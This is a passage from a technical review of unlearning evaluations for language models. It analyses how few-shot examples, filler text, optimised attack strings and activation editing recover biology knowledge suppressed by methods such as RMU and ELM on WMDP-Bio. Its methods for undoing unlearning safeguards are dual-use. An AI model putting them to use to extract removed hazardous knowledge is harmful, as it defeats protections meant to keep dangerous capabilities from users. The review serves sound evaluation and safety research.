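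Their remedy, which they call minimal information injection, is the principle that a test should add as little information to the model as possible. They want researchers to state an injection budget, a fixed limit on how much information the tester may supply. They admit that their ways of measuring this are rough, and the bit count certainly is. Sixteen ordinary examples of 60 tokens each would have room for about 14,400 bits, nearly ten times as much as the attack string, although nobody has optimised them against the model and most of the text is predictable. The important quantity is how much the prompt reveals about the answers to the scored questions, which can be close to nothing if the examples are well chosen.

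Deeb and Roger offer a stricter way to choose the facts for training and scoring. They split the removed facts into a set that the attacker may use and a set that they score, and require that nobody could work out the second from the first. For example, knowing the dates of a hundred other events doesn't reveal whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. As a check, training on the first set must not improve the score on the second for a model that has learned neither. Some WMDP questions test skills and others rely on the same pieces of information, so WMDP didn't meet the requirement, and Deeb and Roger made a version with less overlap.

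A few-shot evaluator can apply the same check by giving the examples to a model never trained on the subject. It also makes sense to report the prompt's length in tokens alongside the number of examples, because speed is measured in examples and five long ones can reveal more than ten short ones.

### Letters, answer texts and guessing

Besides comparing letter probabilities, a grader can score a multiple-choice question by showing the model only the question, computing the average log probability per token of each answer's text, and choosing the answer with the highest average. A grader can also let the model write freely and check what it wrote.

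Feng and colleagues found that the choice of answer format can decide the result. With their attack string in the prompt, an unlearned model scored 53.9% on WMDP-Bio when graded on answer letters, but only 26.3% when graded on freely written answers. Fine-tuning brought the letter scores back to about the original level, while the answer-text scores recovered much less, particularly for models unlearned with NPO. They recommend testing several formats, including those future users are likely to use.

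Letter scores are also the easiest to raise by guessing, and the longest-option trick on WMDP-Bio is only part of the problem. When O'Brien and colleagues gave three large models the options without the questions, the models still chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, whereas three independent random guessers would all be right on about 20.

Removing those 405 questions left the 868 that make up WMDP-Bio Robust MCQA. Some of the removed questions may have tested real knowledge, but losing them does little harm to the restoration test. A biologist, for example, can sometimes spot the only true statement among four without seeing the question.

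The second set, WMDP-Bio Verified Cloze, has 1,076 questions and uses the answer-text method. The model never sees the options, so it can't compare their lengths or learn to favor a certain letter. The set leaves out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as a choice. Few-shot examples for this set would give a question and its answer in words.

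The robust and cloze sets leave less room to measure recovery than the full WMDP-Bio does. The unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained, which serves as the original, scores 52.8% on all of WMDP-Bio, 43.2% on the robust set and 36.3% on the cloze set. An unlearned model at 25% could therefore regain about 28, 18 or 11 points, respectively. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a stronger model, scores 72.4%, 64.6% and 46.3%, so a model like that would be a better starting point for an evaluator.

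Practice with the multiple-choice format seems to matter less. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model and one of their filtered models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice items from other subjects. Both gained about 2 points on the robust set, so the gain would cancel out when the two are compared. They didn't run this check on an unlearned model, whose answering habits may be much further from normal.

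### Sampling error and paired comparisons

A score on 868 questions is an estimate of how the model would do on all the questions one might have asked about the subject. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for right-or-wrong scores:

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n],

where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. At 25% on 868 questions this is about 1.5 points, so a 95% confidence interval stretches about 3 points either way. On the hundred-question bread quiz the standard error would be 4.3 points, too large to tell a rise from 25 to 30 from luck.

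A gain is noisier than a single score because it is the difference between two scores, and the contrast between two gains is noisier still because it involves four. If the four scores' errors were independent, each with a standard error of 1.5 points, the standard error of the contrast would be about 3 points. A contrast smaller than 6 points, or two standard errors, could easily be noise.

Asking every model the same questions helps. Instead of comparing averages, the evaluator works out the difference on each question and then the standard error of those differences. For two scores A and B,

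SE_paired = √[SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r],

where r is the correlation between the scores across questions. With equal errors and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by half. (Miller's worked example has a third, but his formula gives a half.) If all four scores in the contrast were correlated at 0.5, its standard error would drop from about 3 points to about 2.

Pairing helps to the extent that the models tend to get the same questions right. If two models guess at random, their results on each question are uncorrelated, so pairing will help least with a never-trained model or an unlearned model whose curve is flat. It should help more when comparing the original model's results with and without examples.

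The simple formula can also understate the error. If ten questions rely on the same virology paper, a model that knows the paper may get all ten right, so they provide less information than ten independent questions. Miller found that accounting for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

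The formula also doesn't account for the choice of examples. A different eight baking questions might have given a different score, and scoring more questions with the same eight examples won't show whether they would have. O'Brien and colleagues ran each of their prompt attacks three times and reported the spread. An evaluator who wants to compare curves should draw several sets of examples at each k and use the same sets for every model.

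The test also makes many comparisons, across up to three models, several values of k and several kinds of control. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) scored six models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims about which of two models was better were supported only after accounting for both the pairing and the number of comparisons.

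This problem especially affects measurements of speed. On the robust set, with 18 points to regain, R reaches one half after a gain of 9 points, and the sampling error in that gain alone makes R uncertain by roughly 0.1. If an evaluator tries every k from 1 to 16, noise can push R above one half at any of the sixteen values, which makes recovery look faster than it is. Requiring R to stay above one half at the next few values of k would remove many false crossings.

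## Examples from unrelated subjects: willingness to answer or recovered knowledge

If five solved physics questions raise a model's biology score, the most likely cause is that the examples made the model more willing to answer. The rise may still be evidence of surviving biology knowledge, depending on how often the new answers are right. Doshi and Stickland collected some early data on this in 2024, using models that rarely answered multiple-choice questions with a letter.

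### Models that rarely gave a letter

Doshi and Stickland made Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn biology, once with LLMU and once with RMU. Their version of LLMU left out the training on random mismatched answers. The forget set was a sample of Wikipedia articles from biology categories, including some less relevant ones such as biographies of biologists. They then asked the biology questions from MMLU without naming the subject, because naming it made the models more likely to refuse. The unlearned models often wrote a random character instead of one of the answer options.

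The way they chose their models made this failure common. They saved copies of each model throughout the unlearning and looked for one that scored below 20% on the target questions and above 50% on the rest of MMLU. A model that had lost all its biology knowledge but still answered every question would score about 25% on the target questions, so this rule would reject it. A model can score below 20% only by leaving questions unanswered or systematically picking wrong options.

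LLMU also damaged Zephyr's general ability to predict text. Zephyr's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose on ordinary web pages from 7.9 to about 2 billion after LLMU, compared with 10.3 after RMU. Assigning equal probability to each of the roughly 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary would give a perplexity of only about 32,000. Some of the missing answers after LLMU may therefore be due to this general damage rather than to unlearning biology.

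The five solved questions in each few-shot prompt came from one of 17 MMLU subjects, including physics, chemistry, marketing and law, but not biology. Doshi and Stickland also tried about 25 ways of rewording or translating the question. For each model they report only the highest-scoring prompt, excluding prompts with which the model was less than 35% accurate on the questions it answered. For all four models that had unlearned the Wikipedia articles, the best prompt was a set of solved questions.

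### Splitting each gain in two

When unanswered questions count as wrong,

score = answer rate × accuracy when answered.

Doshi and Stickland report the score and the accuracy on answered questions, so dividing the score by that accuracy gives the share of questions the model answered. For Zephyr after LLMU, this is 7.4% / 47.2%, or about 16%. The rates are approximate because the biology score is an average over several subjects.

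| Unlearned model | Subject of the examples | Score | Answer rate | Accuracy when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | high school physics | 7.4% → 25.9% | 16% → 48% | 47% → 54% |
| Zephyr, RMU | professional law | 9.7% → 27.4% | 25% → 78% | 39% → 35% |
| Llama, LLMU | college chemistry | 11.7% → 39.6% | 20% → 62% | 57% → 64% |
| Llama, RMU | jurisprudence | 13.6% → 37.6% | 40% → 89% | 34% → 42% |

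Without examples, the original Zephyr scored 64.6% and the original Llama 69.6%, and both answered practically every question. None of the unlearned models got close to those scores. Llama after LLMU came closest, regaining 28 of the 58 points it had lost.

The answer rate at least doubled in every case, while accuracy when answered changed by 8 points or less. If the physics examples had raised Zephyr's answer rate to 48% but left its accuracy when answered at 47%, its score would have been 22.9%, so answering more often accounts for 15.5 of the 18.5 points it gained. The same calculation for all four models gives these results.

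| Unlearned model | Gain in points | From answering more often | From higher accuracy when answered | Correct among newly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 18.5 | 15.5 | 3.0 | 57% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 17.7 | 20.3 | −2.6 | 34% |
| Llama, LLMU | 27.9 | 23.5 | 4.4 | 68% |
| Llama, RMU | 24.0 | 16.7 | 7.3 | 49% |

So most of each gain came from giving a letter more often. But the last column indicates that the examples also revealed knowledge in three of the models. The column shows the estimated share of newly answered questions that each model got right, which is the gain in score divided by the gain in answer rate. This assumes that the model still answered the questions it had answered before and did equally well on them. A model that had lost its knowledge of biology and started guessing would get about 25% of them right. Zephyr after LLMU got about 57% right and Llama after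 LLMU about 68%, which is close to the original Llama's score on the whole quiz.

Physics questions can't have supplied those answers. Some may come from patterns in the options, but it's hard to see how patterns alone would get a model to 68%. The more natural explanation is that the LLMU models still had much of their biology knowledge and had mostly lost the ability to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, which the examples restored. If so, an evaluator who compared the probabilities of the four letters would probably have found the knowledge without any examples, and the restoration curve would have started high and stayed fairly flat.

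Zephyr after RMU is different. Its new answers were right about a third of the time, which is not much better than guessing.

Reporting only the best prompt exaggerates all of these gains a little. If all 17 subjects helped equally and each score had an independent sampling error of 1.5 points, the highest score would exceed the true value by about 2.7 points on average, nearly as much as the 3.0 points that higher accuracy contributed for Zephyr after LLMU. Sampling error could also explain why law helped one model most and chemistry another, so that difference isn't evidence that the choice of subject matters.

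### The tenfold increase

According to the abstract of Doshi and Stickland's paper, five-shot prompting or simple rephrasing can raise accuracy more than tenfold. Only two increases were that large, and both came from translating the questions for versions of Llama that had unlearned WMDP material with LLMU. They were the Farsi result on cybersecurity and a rise from 3.0% to 37.4% on WMDP-Bio in Hindi. The largest increase from five-shot prompting was 247%, to about three and a half times the original score, for Zephyr with the physics examples.

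The Hindi result also mostly reflects a greater willingness to answer. The model's answer rate rose from about 5% to 77%, while its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59% to 49%. But a model that answers that many questions and gets about half of them right isn't guessing, so this result also suggests that the knowledge survived LLMU.

Solved questions helped much less with the models that had unlearned WMDP material. Doshi and Stickland tested four such models on both biology and cybersecurity, and solved questions were the best prompt in only two of the eight cases. In both, the model was Zephyr after unlearning with RMU, and the examples came from professional law.

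- On biology, its score rose from 14.6% to 27.4%. The answer rate went from 37% to 78%, and accuracy when answered fell from 39% to 35%.
- On cybersecurity, its score rose from 10.6% to 24.1%. The answer rate went from 27% to 65%, and accuracy when answered fell from 40% to 37%.

For Llama after RMU, no prompt reached the 35% threshold on either subject. Doshi and Stickland list this as a limitation of their tests.

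### Which questions the model answers

Without examples, Zephyr after LLMU answered about 16% of biology questions and got 47% of those right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. This may be weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than it appears, because the score covers only the questions the model answered, and those may be unusually easy.

The cybersecurity results show how large this effect can be. The original Zephyr answered nearly all the questions and got 44% of those right. After LLMU, it answered only 22% of the questions but got 64% of those right. Unlearning surely didn't make Zephyr better at cybersecurity, so the unlearned model must have been answering mostly the easier questions, perhaps including some that require only general knowledge and that unlearning therefore barely affected.

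However, a model that knows nothing about any of the questions and can't exploit patterns in the options will get about 25% right, whichever questions it answers. Accuracy well above 25% therefore shows that the model knows something about the questions it answered, but not how much it knows about the others.

One can put rough bounds on the score each model would have got by answering every question. If Zephyr after LLMU had only guessed at the 84 biology questions it left unanswered, it would have got 21 of them right, for a total of about 28%. If it had done as well on those as on the ones it answered, the total would have been 47%. After the physics examples, the two figures are 39% and 54%. The examples raised the lower bound by about 10 points. This is better evidence of surviving knowledge than the rise from 7.4% to 25.9%, because the lower bound already credits the model with guesses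 on unanswered questions before it sees the examples. For Llama after LLMU, the lower bound rose from 32% to 49%. For Zephyr after RMU, it rose only from 28% to 33%, and less than 3 points of that rise would remain if the best-of-17 effect were as large as estimated.

An evaluator who also has the original model can compare the two models more directly by scoring the original on only the questions that the unlearned model answered. If the original gets 90% of those right and the unlearned model gets 54%, the unlearned model has lost access to a good deal of knowledge even where it still answers. Doshi and Stickland don't report this comparison.

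### Letter probabilities behind the missing answers

Another way to deal with selection is to look at what the model would have chosen on the questions it didn't answer. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) did this for WMDP-Bio in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. They recorded whether the model's next token was exactly A, B, C or D, and also which of those four letters the model gave the highest probability, whatever it wrote. If a model knows an answer but fails to write it in the required form, its most probable letter should usually be correct.

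After RMU, Zephyr gave a letter on 37% of the questions and got 39% of those right. On the other 63%, about 800 questions, its most probable letter was correct 25.2% of the time (95% confidence interval roughly 22% to 28%). This is close to chance, so few correct answers could have been hidden by the failure to give a letter. That failure was specific to the target subject, since the same model gave a letter on 95% of a small set of general-knowledge questions.

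These figures help to explain Doshi and Stickland's result with the law examples, because both teams appear to have used the RMU model that Li and colleagues released. Their measurements without examples agree closely, with scores of 14.6% and 14.3% and accuracy on answered questions of 39.1% and 38.7%. The law examples then led the model to answer another 41% of the questions. If it got 25.2% of those right, as its letter probabilities suggest, its score would rise by 10.3 points to 24.9%. The actual score was 27.4%, and picking the best of 17 subjects could produce about the 2.5 points that remain, so the gain gives almost no sign of recovered knowledge.

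Jang and colleagues suggest that RMU's higher accuracy on answered questions supports Doshi and Stickland's view that unlearning mainly suppresses output. The letter probabilities are better evidence, and they count against that view. They are consistent with a model that retains a little accessible knowledge, mostly about questions it already answers, and has no detectable knowledge about the rest. Jang and colleagues later conclude that the models generally aren't hiding knowledge through the format of their answers, and that formatting explains many earlier reports of recovery better than retrieved knowledge does.

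Their other results mostly support this. Zephyr after ELM gave a letter on about 94% of the questions, so answering more often could have raised its score only a little, and its most probable letter was right only 30% of the time. They also tested versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct made with eight different methods, including RMU, ELM and circuit breaking. When they scored these by letter probability, accuracy on WMDP-Bio ranged from 25.3% to 32.5%, compared with the 71.0% that Doshi and Stickland measured for the original Llama. Some methods had also damaged knowledge of other subjects, though. The lowest-scoring version, made with representation noising, got only 37% on general knowledge.

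Unrelated examples seemed to uncover the most knowledge in Doshi and Stickland's LLMU models, but Jang and colleagues didn't test LLMU. The closest of their eight methods is gradient difference, which also combines gradient ascent on the forget set with training that protects other abilities. Its letter score was 27.4%. That makes it less likely that gradient ascent always leaves the knowledge in place and only stops the model from answering with a letter, but the two teams trained on different text and stopped at different points. Scoring Doshi and Stickland's LLMU models by letter probability would show whether their examples recovered knowledge or only restored the models' willingness to answer.

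### Knowledge that letter probabilities miss

A low letter score rules out only the kind of suppression where the model works out the answer but fails to write it. RMU disrupts activations well before the output, so the letters could be uninformative even if the facts are still in the weights. Jang and colleagues found that Hindi filler text with no biology in it raised the letter score of Zephyr after ELM unlearning from about 30% to 57.3%, though most of the other prompts they tried made little difference. Much of that model's biology knowledge was therefore still recoverable when its letter score was near chance. RMU also seems to leave knowledge in the model, since Doshi and Stickland found that fine-tuning on unrelated web text restored accuracy almost to its original level.

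Unrelated examples can therefore fail to help a model that still has the knowledge. They are good at repairing the answer format, so they work well on models that have stopped answering with a letter. If the disruption happens before the model formats its answer, as it seems to after RMU, repairing the format only makes the model guess more often.

Even a genuine rise in letter accuracy may overstate how much usable knowledge has returned. A small study on the forum LessWrong, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, edited the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct after RMU to undo part of the change that unlearning had made. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio, scored by letter probability, rose from 28.0% to 53.9%. But when the model wrote out its reasoning on a sample of the questions whose answers had changed, the reasoning supported the correct option in only 40% of cases, and in 37% it contradicted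 the option or made no sense. On questions the model had got right all along, its reasoning supported the answer 63% of the time, so the unlearned model often reasoned badly even without the intervention. The samples were small, but asking for an explanation is an easy addition to a few-shot test.

Jang and colleagues also tried five-shot prompts on RMU and ELM models. Unlike Doshi and Stickland, they took their examples from WMDP-Bio itself, using questions they didn't score. They report that these examples did not effectively retrieve the unlearned knowledge with either method.

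## Examples and hints from the removed subject

Diamant and colleagues gave ten unlearned models three kinds of solved biology questions. Only one model recovered much of its knowledge, and eight did worse with every kind than with no examples. Earlier tests with summaries and hints had looked more promising, even though solved questions from the removed subject seem the obvious choice for a restoration test because they are the most direct reminder of what a model may still know.

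### In-context relearning of Harry Potter

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of the test, which they called in-context relearning, in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They tested "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that Eldan and Russinovich had made in 2023 by fine-tuning the model on text in which generic content replaced the details specific to the books.

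The task was to continue a short Harry Potter passage. Before the passage, Lynch and colleagues put either the first few lines of the first book or a summary of the series, one or three paragraphs long. They tried to keep the answers out of the summaries, so that new details in the continuation would have to come from the model's weights.

GPT-4 graded each continuation from 0 to 3. Continuations with names or details unique to the series got a 3, which counted as 1 point. Those with typical themes, such as wizards, got a 2, which counted as 0.2 points. Lower grades counted as 0. Familiarity is the average of these points. Without added context, the unlearned model's Familiarity was 0.09, 77% below the original's, which must have been about 0.39. The opening lines and the summaries raised the unlearned model's Familiarity and narrowed the gap with the original, but did not close it.

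Some of that rise could be copying. The long summary mentions Hogwarts, Dumbledore and Muggles, and the grading instructions give credit for Harry Potter names that don't appear in the prompt. If GPT-4 was given only the passage to grade against, and not the summary, the unlearned model could have gained points by repeating "Dumbledore". Two other prompts contain almost nothing to copy. One was a statement that the model knew everything about Harry Potter, and the other was a request for help remembering books that a grandmother used to read aloud. Both produced modest increases.

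On a trivia quiz without reminders, the unlearned model did nearly as well as the original on questions with two options, and better when it had to write a short answer. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the unlearning had taught the model to avoid Harry Potter vocabulary, which it doesn't need to choose between A and B. That doesn't explain the short answers, which do need the vocabulary. An evaluator who used only the quiz would have found nothing to restore, and might have concluded that nobody had tried to remove the subject.

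### Hints about people and algorithms

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for unlearning what a model knows about 200 famous people. It includes nine kinds of prompt meant to bring the knowledge back. The "background hint" prompt adds some information about the person before the question, and the "in-context learning" prompt adds one solved question about the same person. The score measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the response.

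The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 76.4 on plain questions and 77.7 on average across the nine kinds of prompt. It scored 31.6 and 46.7 after gradient ascent, and 21.0 and 24.8 after NPO. But Jin and colleagues name four kinds of prompt as effective, and neither the hint nor the solved question is among them. The four include instructions to answer and multiple-choice versions of the questions.

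One solved question is a weak test. In the bread calculation, it raises accuracy by less than a point. The benchmark is still in use, for instance in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), so a model can pass a current "in-context learning" test that uses only one solved question. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) proposes more varied hints, such as a clue about the forgotten person revealed gradually over a short conversation.

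Jin and colleagues found the largest difference in scores when they changed the format of the test. They trained one version of Llama to reply "I do not know the answer" to questions about the person. It scored 13.4 on questions but 72.7 on filling in blanks in sentences from the person's Wikipedia page, a task on which the original model scored 85.9. The training had taught the model to refuse questions but had left most of the facts in place.

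A hint can also work without adding information. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an unlearned model that got a question wrong because it ignored the word "Northern". When the researchers added an instruction to focus on "How, Northern", the model answered correctly. Those words were already in the question, so they couldn't have taught the model the answer. Such hints recovered nearly twice as much "forgotten" knowledge as sampling answers repeatedly.

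Detailed hints are harder to interpret. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* made three models unlearn 20 well-known algorithms, then gave them programming problems that required those algorithms. The table shows how often each model succeeded.

| Unlearned model | No hint | High-level hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
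| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

The step-by-step hints explain the algorithm in ordinary language, so even a model that had never encountered it could follow them. Most of the gain in the last column could therefore come from the hints teaching the algorithm. The high-level hints describe only the general approach. They added 5 to 9 points on average, but the effect varied widely between algorithms. A high-level hint took Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 0% to 83.6% on Bellman-Ford, a method for finding shortest paths, but made no difference on several other algorithms.

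The researchers also took models that had not unlearned anything and blocked them from writing the names of the algorithms. Success rates fell by 19% to 39%, although the weights hadn't changed. A model that can't produce the right cue may therefore look as if it lacks the knowledge.

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) tested solved questions about a removed subject more directly. They used 5 or 10 of them as unscored examples and measured the probability the model gave to the words of the correct answer. According to their abstract, a handful of examples brings back what existing unlearning methods suppress, but their own method is almost perfectly robust to them.

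That seems to conflict with the mostly flat results of Diamant and colleagues, but Sondej and colleagues used much lighter unlearning. They stopped training once a model's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text had shifted by a small fixed amount. For Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP-Bio, they found that only their own method achieved meaningful unlearning within that limit. If the other methods had barely suppressed the biology, those models could score well after a few examples without having recovered much.

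### Biology examples at three distances

Diamant and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to both Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B: RMU, ELM, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad. OrthoGrad adjusts each forgetting update to avoid harming the model's performance on the text it should retain.

The solved questions came from three sources:

- WMDP-Bio itself, the set the models had to answer.
- A set of 100 safe questions close to the removed subject. GPT-5.2 wrote four for each of 25 topics it had found in WMDP-Bio, and other language models checked them.
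- The high school and college biology questions in MMLU.

In the sample prompt in the paper's appendix, each example gives a question and its answer in words, without options. Only the scored question lists options A to D, so the examples can't show the model that the longest option tends to be right. The scoring compares the probabilities of the four answer letters, so a model can't gain by answering more often either. A large rise in score should come from the model recalling the subject or learning it from the examples.

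The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio.

| Model | No examples | WMDP-Bio examples | Near-subject examples | School and college examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, original | 69.1% | 70.9% | 70.2% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3, RMU | 25.0% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3, ELM | 33.2% | 29.6% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3, NPO | 29.5% | 24.7% | 25.7% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3, SimNPO | 26.1% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
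| Llama-3, OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.8% |
| Zephyr, original | 65.9% | 65.0% | 64.2% | 63.6% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.7% | 24.9% | 24.4% | 28.6% |
| Zephyr, ELM | 26.6% | 39.7% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| Zephyr, NPO | 25.3% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| Zephyr, SimNPO | 45.6% | 26.6% | 26.8% | 26.7% |
| Zephyr, OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 26.6% | 26.6% | 28.8% |

Only Zephyr after ELM clearly recovers. Its restored share, the part of the gap to the original model that the examples close, is 34% with WMDP-Bio examples, 54% with near-subject examples and 79% with school and college examples. The school and college examples did slightly better than the strongest of the three attacks that Diamant and colleagues tried on this model, which reached 54.1% accuracy.

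For Llama-3 after ELM, the restored shares are −10%, 3% and 17%. The best score, 39.1%, is about 6 points (roughly three standard errors) above the score without examples, so the gain is probably real but small.

Every other model got worse with every kind of example. Most of the drops were small, and some could be noise, but Zephyr after SimNPO lost 19 points. General damage may explain why some of the Llama models didn't recover, since RMU had cut Llama's general-knowledge accuracy from 60% to 40% and SimNPO had cut it to 37%. It doesn't explain the result for Zephyr after RMU, which kept nearly all its general knowledge and still got worse with examples.

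Diamant and colleagues also varied the number of examples. ELM's scores generally rose with more examples, then dropped slightly at the highest numbers, while the other methods' scores stayed flat. Under the simple Bayesian account, accuracy should level off rather than drop. Small models may perform poorly on very long prompts, or the later examples may have strengthened the suppression. In either case, an evaluator who tried only one very long prompt would underestimate the recovery.

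On cybersecurity, not even ELM recovered much. There was less to recover, because the original models scored only 44% and 42%.

### Why closer examples restored less

For both ELM models, the WMDP-Bio examples restored the least and the school and college examples the most. If the examples had worked by teaching the models, the order should have been the opposite, because a WMDP-Bio question is more likely than a college biology question to help answer another WMDP-Bio question. Under the simplest version of the Bayesian account, the WMDP-Bio examples should also have restored the most, because they identify the subject most precisely. The school and college examples were not simply better written, since the original Zephyr scored 63.6% with them and 65.0% with the WMDP-Bio examples.

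A likely explanation is that vocabulary from the removed subject triggers the suppression. Dang and colleagues found that a single term from the forget set could disrupt an unlearned model on general-knowledge questions, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, treats this as a separate failure from the recovery of forgotten knowledge. A WMDP-Bio example would then make biology knowledge more relevant to the answer but also strengthen the suppression. Diamant and colleagues didn't test this explanation, so it is only an inference from the order of the scores.

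The bread calculation shows how large the second effect could be. In that calculation, each example tripled the odds that the model would answer as an expert, and eight examples brought accuracy to 69%. If the forbidden words in each example also halved those odds, the net multiplier would be 1.5, and eight examples would bring accuracy to only 34%.

Diamant and colleagues also scored the models on the near-subject questions themselves, and the result supports the explanation. On the same questions, Zephyr after ELM got 28% right without examples, 77% after WMDP-Bio examples and 93% after near-subject examples, so the WMDP-Bio examples again helped less. But this comparison is less clean, because near-subject examples may reveal facts that help with other questions on the same topic.

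The examples may not need to be about biology. Jang and colleagues raised Zephyr after ELM to 57.3% on WMDP-Bio with Hindi filler text, slightly more than any of the biology examples achieved. Perhaps almost anything that makes the prompt look unlike ELM's training text weakens the suppression, and the school and college examples worked best because they contained the fewest words that trigger it. Geography examples would test this. If they also brought the model to about 56%, the biology in the examples would have contributed little. The gain would still be evidence of stored knowledge, because geography examples can't teach the model virology.

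The order also helps to explain why Jang and colleagues found that five solved WMDP-Bio questions, the kind of example that works worst, did not effectively restore ELM's knowledge. An evaluator looking for suppressed knowledge should probably start with a harmless neighbouring subject and move closer to the removed one.

### Why so many scores are 24.7%

The four methods other than ELM have 24 scores with examples, and twelve of these are either 24.67% or 24.74%, which is 314 or 315 correct answers out of 1,273. If the models had guessed independently at random, their totals would typically have differed from the expected 318 by about 15, so this much agreement is very unlikely to be chance.

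The models were probably giving the same letter to nearly every question. If a model always answers C, its score is the share of questions for which C is correct, so all models that do this get the same score. A strong enough preference for one letter would make a model answer this way under letter-probability scoring. Diamant and colleagues don't report which letters the models chose, so this too is an inference.

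Their other results fit it well. With examples in the prompt, the same four methods scored exactly 25% on the 100 near-subject questions in 14 of 16 cases, and 26% in the other two. On cybersecurity, the score 26.57% appears five times across two of the Llama models, with and without attack prompts.

A model that always gives the same letter may still know the answers. Suppose that on every question where A is wrong, model B from the bread quiz gives A a probability of 70%, the correct letter 14%, and the two remaining letters 8% each. It always answers A and gets about 25 right, but its second choice is correct every time A is wrong. An evaluator with access to the letter probabilities could find this knowledge by subtracting each letter's average score over the whole quiz. An evaluator with only the written answers could count how often the model chose each letter, and should treat the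 result as uninformative if nearly all the answers are the same letter.

The examples seem to have caused this in some models. Zephyr after SimNPO got 67% of the near-subject questions right without examples and exactly 25% with them, so it could distinguish the options when no examples were given. The format may be part of the cause. Each example ends with an answer in words, so an unlearned model might predict words again, and the letter probabilities would then reflect a default preference. But the original models had no difficulty with the same prompts, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

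### What makes ELM easier to shift

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) describes ELM as training a model to mimic someone without knowledge of the subject. This is close to the bread calculation, where unlearning makes the model less likely to answer as an expert but leaves the expert's knowledge intact. A novice is unlikely to solve several biology questions in a row, so a prompt full of correct answers should push the model back toward answering as an expert. RMU disrupts the activations for text about the target subject, which may leave no usable expert knowledge for the examples to restore. Jang and colleagues similarly conclude that ELM appears to suppress knowledge at the output without removing it from the model's internal representations, and that RMU's removal is more robust.

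However, the expert-and-novice explanation can't be complete. Correct answers to WMDP-Bio questions should be better evidence of an expert than correct answers to school biology questions, yet they helped least. The trigger effect could account for that, but nobody has tested that explanation in these models.

It also doesn't explain why Llama-3 after ELM recovered so little. Diamant and colleagues used the weights that ELM's developers had released, so their own tuning can't have caused the difference. ELM may have suppressed biology more broadly in Zephyr, whose accuracy on school and college biology fell from 72% to 46% after unlearning, while Llama's fell only from 75% to 66%. If Zephyr had learned to answer as a novice in all of biology, ordinary biology questions with correct answers would directly contradict that role. They would have less effect on a model that acts as a novice only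 on the hazardous part.

Putting random answers in the examples would help test the expert-and-novice explanation. Wrong answers should remove most of the gain if the model recovers because the original answers show expertise, but they should matter much less if it recovers because the examples change the context, as the Hindi filler did.

### Flat curves in models that still had the knowledge

After unlearning with OrthoGrad, Llama-3 stayed at about 25% accuracy when given examples, whatever their source. A stronger extraction method in the same study raised its accuracy to 62%, compared with 69% for the original model, so most of the knowledge was still recoverable. An evaluator who tried only the examples would naturally conclude that there was nothing to recover.

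The same happened with several other models. The table compares the best score with examples to the score that the stronger method reached.

| Unlearned model | Best score with examples | Stronger extraction method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, OrthoGrad | 24.8% | 62.5% |
| Llama-3, SimNPO | 24.7% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3, NPO | 26.5% | 54.2% |
| Zephyr, NPO | 24.7% | 51.7% |
| Zephyr, OrthoGrad | 28.8% | 47.4% |

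Some of these results are more convincing than others. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% on WMDP-Bio, so the 47.4% for Zephyr after OrthoGrad could come mostly from better guessing. Feng and colleagues also showed that an optimised prompt could add 14 points to the score of a model that had never unlearned anything. However, Llama-3 after OrthoGrad scored 27.4% without examples, so a 14-point gain would bring it to only about 41%, and its score with examples was far higher. For that model and for Llama-3 after SimNPO, surviving knowledge is the more plausible explanation.

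The stronger method requires the unlearned model's weights and the original model, so an outside evaluator with only query access couldn't have run it. Two other methods in the study, which work through conversation alone, left the OrthoGrad-unlearned Llama-3 at 24.7%. Every test available to that evaluator would have led to the wrong conclusion.

Even the stronger method can miss knowledge that remains after unlearning. It raised Llama-3's score after RMU only to 28%, which could be mistaken for real removal. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which changing an unlearned model's internal activations, but not its weights, brought WMDP-Bio accuracy to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The LessWrong study discussed earlier also raised a Llama model's score after RMU by editing its activations.

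## The same prompts given to models that never learned the subject

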